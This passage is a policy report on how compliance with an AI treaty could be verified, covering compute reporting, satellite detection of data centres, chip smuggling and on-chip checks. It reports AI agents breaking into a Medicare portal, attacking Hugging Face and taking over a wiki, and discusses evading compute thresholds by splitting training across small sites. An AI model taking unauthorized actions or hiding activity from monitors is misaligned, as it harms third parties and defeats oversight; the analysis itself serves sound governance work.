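Neither the argument nor the objections address how anyone would know whether states were complying. A government that copied the treaty's text for AI would get the yearly reports and the small secretariat, but not the independent measuring stations that detected the CFC-11 emissions.

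### The reporting that already exists

Companies and governments already report some information about AI under separate schemes. As adopted, the main ones provide for the following:

| Scheme | Who reports to whom | What they report | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | Companies to the OECD, voluntarily | Answers to questions about how they manage risks | No auditor; the OECD publishes the answers |
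| EU AI Act (2024) | Companies to the European Commission | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations; serious incidents | The Commission can demand documents and test models |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | States to a conference of the parties | What they have done to apply the convention | The other parties |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Large developers to the state's emergency office | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risk assessments | The attorney general can seek penalties |
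| UN scientific panel and global dialogue (2025) | Nobody has to report | Nothing | Nobody |

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire for AI companies on behalf of the G7 in February 2025. Readers can compare a company's answers with what it says elsewhere, but companies can decline to take part. The UN's panel of 40 experts summarizes research for governments, so it is more like the ozone treaty's Scientific Assessment Panel than the treaty's Secretariat.

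The EU has the most power to check. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach the threshold. It must also record the compute and energy it used. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine these companies up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California gives developers 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's 2025 law gives them 72 hours. Neither state has to pass what it learns to an international body. Countries do report internationally under the Council of Europe's convention, but more about their laws and policies than about particular models or data centres.

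Military AI is largely missing from all this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found exemptions for defence and national security in the EU's Act and in comparable rules elsewhere. Governments often regulate defence and security systems through unpublished documents, so outsiders cannot tell whether any rules exist. Trager and colleagues also leave out AI built under a state's direct authority for its military or intelligence services. A national report could be accurate about every company in the country and still omit a large government project.

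### One number on its way to the international body

Compute is the figure most likely to appear in reports, since several of these rules use it as a threshold. A company can calculate it from its hardware:

- compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second (about the speed of a leading chip in 2023), and achieves 40 per cent of that speed:

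- 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 = 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations

A common rule of thumb gives a second estimate from the model itself. Training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a short piece of text) that it learns from. If the model has 500 billion parameters and the company used 20 trillion tokens, then:

- 6 × 500 billion × 20 trillion = 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations

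The two results agree well, so a regulator who had both sets of inputs would have some reason to trust the total, but less if the same employee had supplied all the inputs.

An honest company could still report the wrong number. The share of top speed is often an estimate. If it were 30 per cent instead of 40, the first result would fall to 4.7 × 10²⁵. Companies also train models further by trial and error after the main run. If that took another 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the total, using the original 40 per cent, would be 1.02 × 10²⁶, just above California's threshold of 10²⁶. California's law counts this later training, but a company that followed a different definition could leave it out in good faith.

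A company could try to avoid the rules by dividing the work among several data centres. Trager and colleagues foresaw this and wanted operators to report customers who train advanced models, so that regulators could add up the work done at each site. But the company might not need to divide the work. A data centre with 900 of the chips in this example would need no licence under their suggested limit of 1,000, yet it could complete 10²⁴ operations in about 32 days. The developer would still need a licence for the model, but if it didn't apply for one, there would be no licensed operator to report it.

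The national regulator would receive the figure next. It might lack the staff to question the company's method, or might keep the figure secret to protect a national champion. Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators could eventually check whether a company had trained a model on the hardware it declared. Without such a check, the regulator would be passing on the company's unverified figure as an official one.

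Under their plan, the figure for a particular model might never reach the international body. A state would supply information about its regulations, and the body would decide whether they met the standard. Tracking the location and ownership of chips is optional. Without it, the body would know less about quantities of compute than the Ozone Secretariat knows about quantities of refrigerant.

The threshold also goes out of date. Trager and colleagues give the example of a new training method that is ten times as efficient. A model that once took 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train would then take 5 × 10²³, which is below their threshold of 10²⁴. The company would not have to report it, although the model would be just as capable. CFC-11 destroys as much ozone per tonne as it did in 1987, so the ozone treaty's parties have never had this problem with it. To keep an AI threshold current, the body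 would need to know how efficient the best methods were, and companies are reluctant to reveal that.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

Reports about incidents raise different problems from reports about quantities. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending broke into a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had already failed to get unpublished data from another health agency, and it retrieved public and non-public data from the portal. The article draws on emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

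OpenAI both found the breach and reported it. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, seems not to have noticed anything. The delay had several parts:

| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record until OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email until the Prime Minister's office knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

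OpenAI found the breach in a review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It then emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, which Services Australia's security team checked once a day. The team saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reported that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach at the UN General Assembly later that month.

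On these facts, only self-reporting worked, and it worked badly, though outsiders played an indirect part. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that OpenAI began its review after another of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with that investigation, who said OpenAI noticed the attack only well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. If nobody outside OpenAI had detected the July attack, the company might not have looked back at June.

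OpenAI has not always disclosed incidents voluntarily. Its agents also took over a German wiki site, which the company confirmed only after a Reuters investigation, according to Fortune (Nolan, 2026). Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks. The company volunteered the other incident, which its victim had missed, within a few months of this one. Outsiders cannot estimate from these two cases how many more incidents there were.

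Governments can have incidents of their own to report. According to Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches*, the UK's AI Security Institute, a state body, disclosed that agents it was testing had taken unauthorized actions, some directed at real people. An international body that relied on national institutes would sometimes need them to report their own incidents, as this institute did.

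OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and conceded that it should have handled its response better. The incident may well have fallen outside both California's and the EU's reporting rules. California's law mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe, and the EU's duties apply to models that companies put on the market, whereas this was an internal model.

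In November 2026, Australia's government announced plans for an AI regulator that could penalize companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The official recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), was only to "consider" mandatory reporting, though The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presented it as settled. The government accepted all 18 recommendations, and legislation could follow in 2027.

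A reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of recording the breach, Australia would have learned of it roughly 26 days earlier. The 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach would have remained, because the company had not yet noticed it. To shorten that period, a regulator would have to require companies to monitor their agents during training, and then check that they did.

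An international body modelled on the Ozone Secretariat would have been slower still. Under the Protocol's yearly reporting deadline, an incident in June 2026 could go unreported until September 2027. The report would also come from the United States, because OpenAI is American, even though the victim was Australian. An AI treaty would need a separate rule requiring companies or their governments to warn the affected state directly, at a monitored address.

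### What a small secretariat could check from its desk

The Ozone Secretariat's most useful check is to compare one country's exports with another's imports. An AI secretariat could do something similar with chips, because chipmakers keep their own sales records and other companies train most of the models. Trager and colleagues describe the chip supply chain as highly concentrated, so a few manufacturers could provide most of the data. They recommend that governments explore a registry in which every chip has a unique number and a recorded owner.

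Suppose manufacturers declare that they have delivered 100,000 advanced chips to a country, and its data centres declare 82,000. The other 18,000 might be in a warehouse, in small data centres below the reporting limit, in a military laboratory or in another country. Anyone using them all could do more than three training runs a year of the size in the earlier example. The secretariat could write to the government and ask where they were. The ozone treaty's parties had no such specific question to put to a named country in May 2018.

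The military exemption would weaken this check considerably. A government could answer that the missing chips were a matter of national security, and the secretariat could not tell a lawful military project from a secret commercial one. It would help to require states to declare the total number of chips in exempt use, but not their location or purpose. Rivals could still learn something about a country's military capacity from that total, so the leading states might refuse.

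Electricity contracts could provide a second check, where companies or utilities disclose them. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, 20,000 chips need 28 megawatts. A company that declared 20,000 chips but had contracted for 70 megawatts would have enough power for 50,000. It might be planning to expand or sharing the site with other customers, so the gap would again be a reason to ask, not proof of a violation. A contract also shows only the most power a site can draw, and is little guide to how much it has used.

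Companies' public statements are free to collect. A company may tell investors how many chips it owns, describe a model's size in a technical paper, and report its compute to a regulator. An analyst could use the two formulas above to check whether these figures are consistent. Companies exaggerate to investors, though, and now tend to keep technical details private, so the check would work best on those that publish most.

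A secretariat as small as the ozone treaty's could probably check governments' reports against records from chip manufacturers and utilities, because far fewer companies train the largest models than make foam in China. Getting the records would be harder than analysing them. Companies would have no reason to hand over commercial records unless national law required it, and the governments passing those laws would be the ones whose reports the secretariat was checking.

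Even complete records of chips and power would show only how much computing a company could have done. They would not show whether it had trained a new model or served customers with an old one, or whether it had tested the model properly. They also would not have shown any sign of the Medicare breach, which took one agent about an hour on hardware that OpenAI was entitled to use.

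## What outsiders could detect about AI development

A secretariat could compare records of chips and electricity only if companies and governments handed them over. To catch a false report, outsiders would need evidence they could collect without asking, as scientists did with CFC-11. Satellite photographs of very large data centres provide some evidence, but much of what an AI agreement might regulate happens inside buildings and leaves no trace outside them.

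### Why scientists could measure CFC-11

Winds spread CFC-11 around the globe, so all emissions add to one worldwide total, and scientists could sample the gas far from its source. NOAA's staff filled flasks in Hawaii, where China had no say over the sampling. The gas also breaks down so slowly that more than 90 per cent of what a factory released in 2015 was still in the air five years later, so scientists who started looking late had lost very little evidence. The ban made the readings easier to interpret, because any rise in emissions needed an explanation.

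Computing does not add to any such total. A training run that draws 40 megawatts for 100 days uses about 96 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. That heat soon disperses, and nobody can sample the air a year later to calculate how much training the world has done. Outsiders have to rely on other kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | How long it lasts | Who can collect it | What it measures |
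|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 in the air | Decades | Anyone with flasks and a good laboratory | Total emissions |
| A large data centre | As long as the building stands | Anyone who buys satellite images | Roughly how much computing the site could do |
| Chip sales | As long as somebody keeps the records | Mainly manufacturers, dealers and customs officers | Chips delivered, but not what they are used for |
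| A released model | As long as people have access to it | Anyone with access | Some of what the model can do |
| An insider's account | As long as memories and documents survive | Whoever the insider trusts | Potentially anything |
| Activity inside the chips | As long as the operator keeps logs | The operator | What the chips were computing |

### Spotting data centres from above

The research group Epoch AI runs a public tracker of AI data centres that initially covered 13 of the largest in the United States, according to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Its researchers usually learn of a site from news, company announcements, other databases or social media, and then look for it in satellite images. The group's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with rows of fans, a line of backup generators, and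 an electrical substation.

The cooling equipment also gives a rough measure of capacity, because a site must remove about as much energy in heat as it uses in electricity. At a Google site in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans at 5.5 metres across, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost identical to the figure in a permit. But they first estimated one Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size, because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another. By their own analysis, about four in five of their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

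Local permits are often more informative than images. Backup generators burn diesel, so a US data centre normally needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and power of its generators. Applications may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Many other countries publish less of this information.

On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its tracker covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The tracker misses many sites below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a lot of computing capacity. Amazon's standard buildings are hard to assess because they can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling outside. Even when Epoch AI's researchers know a site well, they may not know which company is renting it.

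The 46 per cent figure is not the chance of finding a secret site. Most of the companies in the tracker had announced their projects, applied for permits or attracted reporters, whereas a government hiding a data centre would try to avoid all three. But the researchers had a small budget and relied on public sources, and an intelligence agency could do much better.

Satellite images are most useful for checking what somebody has already said about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with its builder's announcements. The builder said on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

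A second case in the same study is closer to the discovery of the CFC-11 emissions. Elon Musk's company xAI had been offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. By April 2025, photographs from a specially commissioned flight showed 35. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Outsiders could detect the extra turbines because they stood outdoors, where they could be counted from the air, and the permit set a number. A limit on AI training would be much harder to check this way.

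### How large a secret training run would be

Whether satellites could find a secret training run depends on how many chips it needs. Rearranging the formula for compute gives:

- chips = total operations ÷ (speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds)

For 10²⁶ operations, California's reporting threshold, in 100 days on chips that each do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that speed:

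- 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000) = about 29,000 chips
- 29,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = about 40 megawatts

Newer chips are faster and need more power. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, which works out at 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI believes that most leading companies now train with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the speed to 4.5 × 10¹⁵. If a chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, Epoch AI's ratios for servers, networking and cooling bring the total to about 2.9 kilowatts per chip.

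| Training run | Older chips | Power | Newer chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations at one site | 29,000 | 40 MW | 6,400 | 19 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations, each of ten sites | 2,900 | 4 MW | 640 | 1.9 MW |
| 10²⁷ operations at one site | 289,000 | 405 MW | 64,000 | 188 MW |
| 10²⁷ operations, each of ten sites | 29,000 | 40 MW | 6,400 | 19 MW |

If the company used 16-bit numbers, the figures for the newer chips would double. The ten-site figures are also somewhat too low, because splitting a run wastes computing power, though Rahman concluded that recent methods have made splitting feasible.

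Satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Sites of that size usually have large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place beside a small building. A 1-megawatt site has coolers like those of a hospital or supermarket, and a 0.1-megawatt site fits in a 12-metre container. By the 10-megawatt standard, satellites should reveal all the sites in the table except those that split a run of 10²⁶ operations between them.

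The evidence for the 10-megawatt figure is thin. It comes from a single test of image-recognition software, which found every data centre above that size and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that other methods or an intelligence agency might find data centres below 10 megawatts.

The number of buildings to check also rises steeply as sites get smaller. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for analysts to examine each one. It put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000, among millions of ordinary businesses that use as much electricity.

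As chips improve, the same training run will use less power and be harder to detect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) reports that chips do about 1.6 times as much computing per watt each year as the year before. At that rate, a run that needs 40 megawatts today would need only about 10 in three years.

Electricity use can reveal a site that satellites miss, but outsiders usually need the utility's help to detect it. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider electricity data less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier for governments to share. They suggest that inspectors might also have to visit every aluminium smelter, because smelters use so much power that a state could convert one into a data centre without a noticeable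 change in demand. Heat-sensing satellites may help too. The Federation of American Scientists notes that one launched in March 2026 can resolve details 3.5 metres across, which is probably fine enough to show a data centre's coolers and substations at work.

### How much could stay hidden

Total chip production is AI's closest equivalent to the global concentration of CFC-11. If analysts know how many chips exist and who owns most of them, the remainder limits the size of any secret project. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, start with 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them, and attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China as a whole and 3.4 million to a mixture of small and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million.

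Outsiders could check countries' reports against estimates of chip output, much as scientists compared reported CFC-11 production with measured emissions, but the chip estimates are less trustworthy. Scientists measured the concentration of CFC-11 themselves, whereas estimates of chip output depend heavily on what manufacturers and their investors disclose. A country that made its own chips in state factories could keep its output and sales secret. For now that would be difficult for the most advanced chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of them and only three firms make the fast memory they need.

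Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state was actively hiding a data centre, outsiders could not rule out one with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) suggests that even a very unusual site would be easiest to detect during construction or maintenance. Most large data centres take well over a year to build, so outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing one before it began operating, whereas they had no warning in the CFC-11 case.

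The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much AI computing power China could divert before the United States had unambiguous evidence, if China began a competent effort one year before an agreement between the two countries. A comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the estimate as 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's total, with 80 per cent confidence, though the forecasters consider their model very uncertain. The world's stock at the end of 2025 was equal to about 22 million H100 chips, so even the low figure would be about 22,000. Using 8-bit numbers, that many chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in about 66 days.

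These estimates cover the size of a hidden project but give little idea of how long it would stay hidden. That matters at least as much, because the world could tolerate five years of extra CFC-11 emissions, but a secret AI project might need only months to reach its goal.

### What chip smuggling shows about outside detection

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and many people have tried to evade the restrictions. Their cases are the best available evidence of how well outsiders can track AI hardware.

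Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the allegations made up to the end of 2025, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes some of the earlier ones. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data. Prosecutors have brought more cases since, as reported in the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) and China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The main allegations are:

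| Case | Who made it public | Quantity alleged |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of Supermicro, a US server maker | US prosecutors | Servers worth $2.5 billion, with about 80,000 chips |
| Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore | Bloomberg's reporters | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for |
| Three people in Singapore | Police | Servers worth $390 million |
| Owner of a California technology company, October 2026 | US prosecutors | Servers worth over $300 million |
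| Nine people in Taiwan, including an Nvidia manager, August 2026 | Taiwanese prosecutors | 130 of Nvidia's B300 servers |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, 2023 to 2025 | C4ADS | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million |
| Chinese universities and institutes, 2025 to 2026 | C4ADS | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million |

Courts have not yet tested most of these claims, and some of the chips may never have reached China. In the Megaspeed case, reporters compared the company's imports of at least 136,000 Nvidia chips with the approximately 86,000 that Nvidia had counted at the company's sites. An AI secretariat could make the same comparison without inspecting the sites itself if it had the manufacturer's records.

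Reporters also found smugglers by asking sellers, much as the Environmental Investigation Agency had telephoned foam makers. In 2024 The New York Times found nearly 100 Chinese shops that claimed to sell restricted chips and spoke to 11 of them, and The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. Selling the chips is legal in China, so dealers had little reason to hide from anyone who might be a customer, including reporters. But a government laboratory that bought chips for its own secret use would not need to advertise.

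Smuggling allegations up to the end of 2025 add up to the computing power of almost 300,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates the true total at 660,000, or roughly a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling outsiders detect. Epoch AI assumed a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the figure is an informed guess. A separate calculation based on the number of Chinese dealers gave a similar total, but it also relied on guesses about how much each dealer sold.

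Chip smuggling is much easier to detect than to measure. With CFC-11, scientists knew the global rise in emissions fairly well before they could name a single firm. Smuggling investigations produce names, invoices and photographs, which are the evidence a non-compliance case needs. But prosecutors can seize documents and arrest people only because national laws forbid these exports. An international body would have no such powers unless governments granted them. Without them, it would depend on prosecutors in one country being willing to bring cases that could embarrass another.

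### What outsiders can learn from a released model

Anyone with an ordinary account can test a model without further permission. They can find out whether it writes working code, explains how to make a weapon or breaks its maker's published rules. If it does something its maker reported it could not do, the report was wrong. Failing a test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because a different prompt, better tools or further training might bring the ability out, and the model might behave differently if the prompt looked like a test.

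Testers learn much less about how a company made the model. If the company publishes the model's parameters, anyone can count them, but outsiders can't simply count the tokens used in training. Suppose the developer of the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier example declared 20 trillion tokens but used 40 trillion. Its training compute would be 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the declared figure and above California's threshold. The model might seem suspiciously good for its declared compute, but better data or methods could also explain that.

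Outsiders could not settle which chips the Chinese company DeepSeek had used to train one of its models, even though they had both the model and a technical paper about it. DeepSeek wrote that it had used only H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier US rules. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told a US House committee that large-scale smuggling of H100s raised the question of whether this was true.

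Companies used to make such checks easier by publishing more about their models. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published details of GPT-3's design, training and data in 2020, and that Google published research in 2022 on how compute, data and design affect a model's abilities. Leading companies now keep most of this information secret, which makes outside testing more important but leaves testers with less to compare their results with.

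### Insiders and the laws that protect them

Employees can reveal what no satellite or test can show, such as a skipped safety review or a false figure in a report. OpenAI employees have already exposed one AI incident by telling Reuters about the agents that had taken over a German wiki. Five of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include protection for whistleblowers. Rahman ranks whistleblowing among the most effective ways to uncover training that is split between small sites.

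An example with invented numbers shows why large projects are more exposed. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, regardless of what the others do:

- 200 people: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = an 87 per cent chance that at least one reports it
- 20 people: 1 − 0.99²⁰ = an 18 per cent chance

Real colleagues influence one another, and a government might choose only people it trusts, so the true chances could be far lower. Some staff might also know too little to recognize a violation. For example, an engineer who maintains the cooling system may not know what the chips are computing.

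The law already protects some AI whistleblowers. California's SB 53 covers employees who work on critical safety risks. Developers of the most advanced models may not punish them for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law, and large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act. These protections help most when a company is deceiving its regulator.

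Whistleblower protections help much less when the government itself is the offender. California's SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to people within the company, but not to an international body. A scientist on a secret military project might face prison for contacting one. The Soviet biologists who preserved the true whaling records waited until the Soviet Union had collapsed to release them. An AI treaty could require its members to protect people who report to the treaty body and could offer them asylum, but a government hiding a serious violation would have little reason to honor that requirement.

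### What leaves little outside trace

Outsiders cannot see what a data centre's computations are for. A data centre that trains a new model can have the same chips, coolers and electricity bill as one that answers customers' questions with an old model. Power demand might vary differently over time, but an operator could hide this by running both kinds of work at once. Outsiders could therefore check a treaty limit on the number of chips much more easily than a limit on training.

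Skipped safety measures leave even less evidence. A company that spends two weeks testing a model instead of three months uses slightly less computing power, and nothing outside its offices changes. Outsiders might learn of the omission after an accident, or if the released model failed in a way that proper tests would have revealed.

Outsiders cannot test a model that a company uses only for its own work. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal ran on an internal model, and Australia learned of the breach only because OpenAI reported it. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* identifies a related gap in data on how far companies have automated their own research. If AI speeds up the development of its successors, the most important changes may happen before companies release a model that the public can test.

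Better algorithms are perhaps the hardest development to monitor, because they can consist of a few lines of code or an idea in somebody's head. Rahman uses an estimate that they make training three times as efficient each year. Combined with chips that do 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year, this cuts the power needed to reach a given level of ability almost fivefold in a year. A model that took 40 megawatts to train could take about 8 a year later, which is below the size that satellites reliably detect. The most advanced models have so far kept growing, so the leading projects remain visible. But if an agreement tried to hold everyone at today's level of ability, violating it would take less power each year and become harder to detect.

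### Could inspections and the chips themselves fill the gaps?

Supporters of AI agreements reply that a treaty need not rely on what outsiders can see. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include on-site inspectors, and four include monitoring devices built into or attached to the chips.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) divides the task into checking declared activity and looking for undeclared activity. For declared activity, inspectors would confirm that a company had produced its models as it claimed and that its test results were genuine. They could, for example, rerun a small part of the declared training and compare the results. For undeclared activity, inspectors would account for all the computing at known sites, and others would search for hidden sites. The paper proposes six layers of evidence, so that the system could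 still work if one failed. One layer uses security features inside the chips, others use separate devices that monitor the chips from outside, and the rest rely largely on people.

Checks on the chips themselves could reveal the purpose of a computation, which satellites cannot. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) describes software that tries to distinguish training from other work by reading the activity figures that chips already report. It could help a cloud company catch a customer who trains a model while claiming to do something else. But if the chips' owner were cheating, they could switch off the reporting or supply false figures, so the method would need tamper-proof hardware to guarantee that the figures were real.

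Chips could also help to prove where they are. A trusted computer sends a chip a coded question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The signal must go there and back, so a chip that answers within 4 milliseconds must be less than 600 kilometres away. Rahman considers this promising if manufacturers build it into a large enough share of chips. If a group of chips suddenly stopped answering, that would be a warning. But the system would not cover older chips without the feature, or any that a country made for itself.

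Scher and colleagues propose that owners switch off any chips that inspectors cannot monitor securely, and that inspectors keep checking that the chips stay off. This would probably work, since an idle data centre uses little power and gives off little heat, but it would be very expensive for countries whose economies depended on AI.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites is the weakest part of these plans. Inspectors and secure chips can control only known hardware. If a treaty tracked every new chip from the factory, the search would be needed mainly at the start, to find chips sold before tracking began. The longer governments wait, the more untracked chips there will be.

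If training were split between many small sites, inspectors who found one might still struggle to prove a violation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* points out that the site's owner could deny that it was part of anything forbidden. Inspectors would need records or witnesses to connect it with the others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training continues to improve, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest runs.

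Several of these methods also lack basic things an inspectorate needs. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately considered only whether detection was technically possible. They left open who would run the system, how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and what would happen after somebody found a violation. The ozone treaty's parties had the most trouble with these points, even when they had good measurements.

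Stronger checks would require companies and armies to reveal more secrets, so governments would have to decide how much doubt they could accept. An article in War on the Rocks compares this with the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban, when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a year were enough. The treaty they signed that year banned tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from the fallout, but left out underground tests, which inspectors would have had to check for. Governments negotiating over AI might make a similar bargain by limiting very large data centres, which satellites can see, and leaving out what happens inside them.
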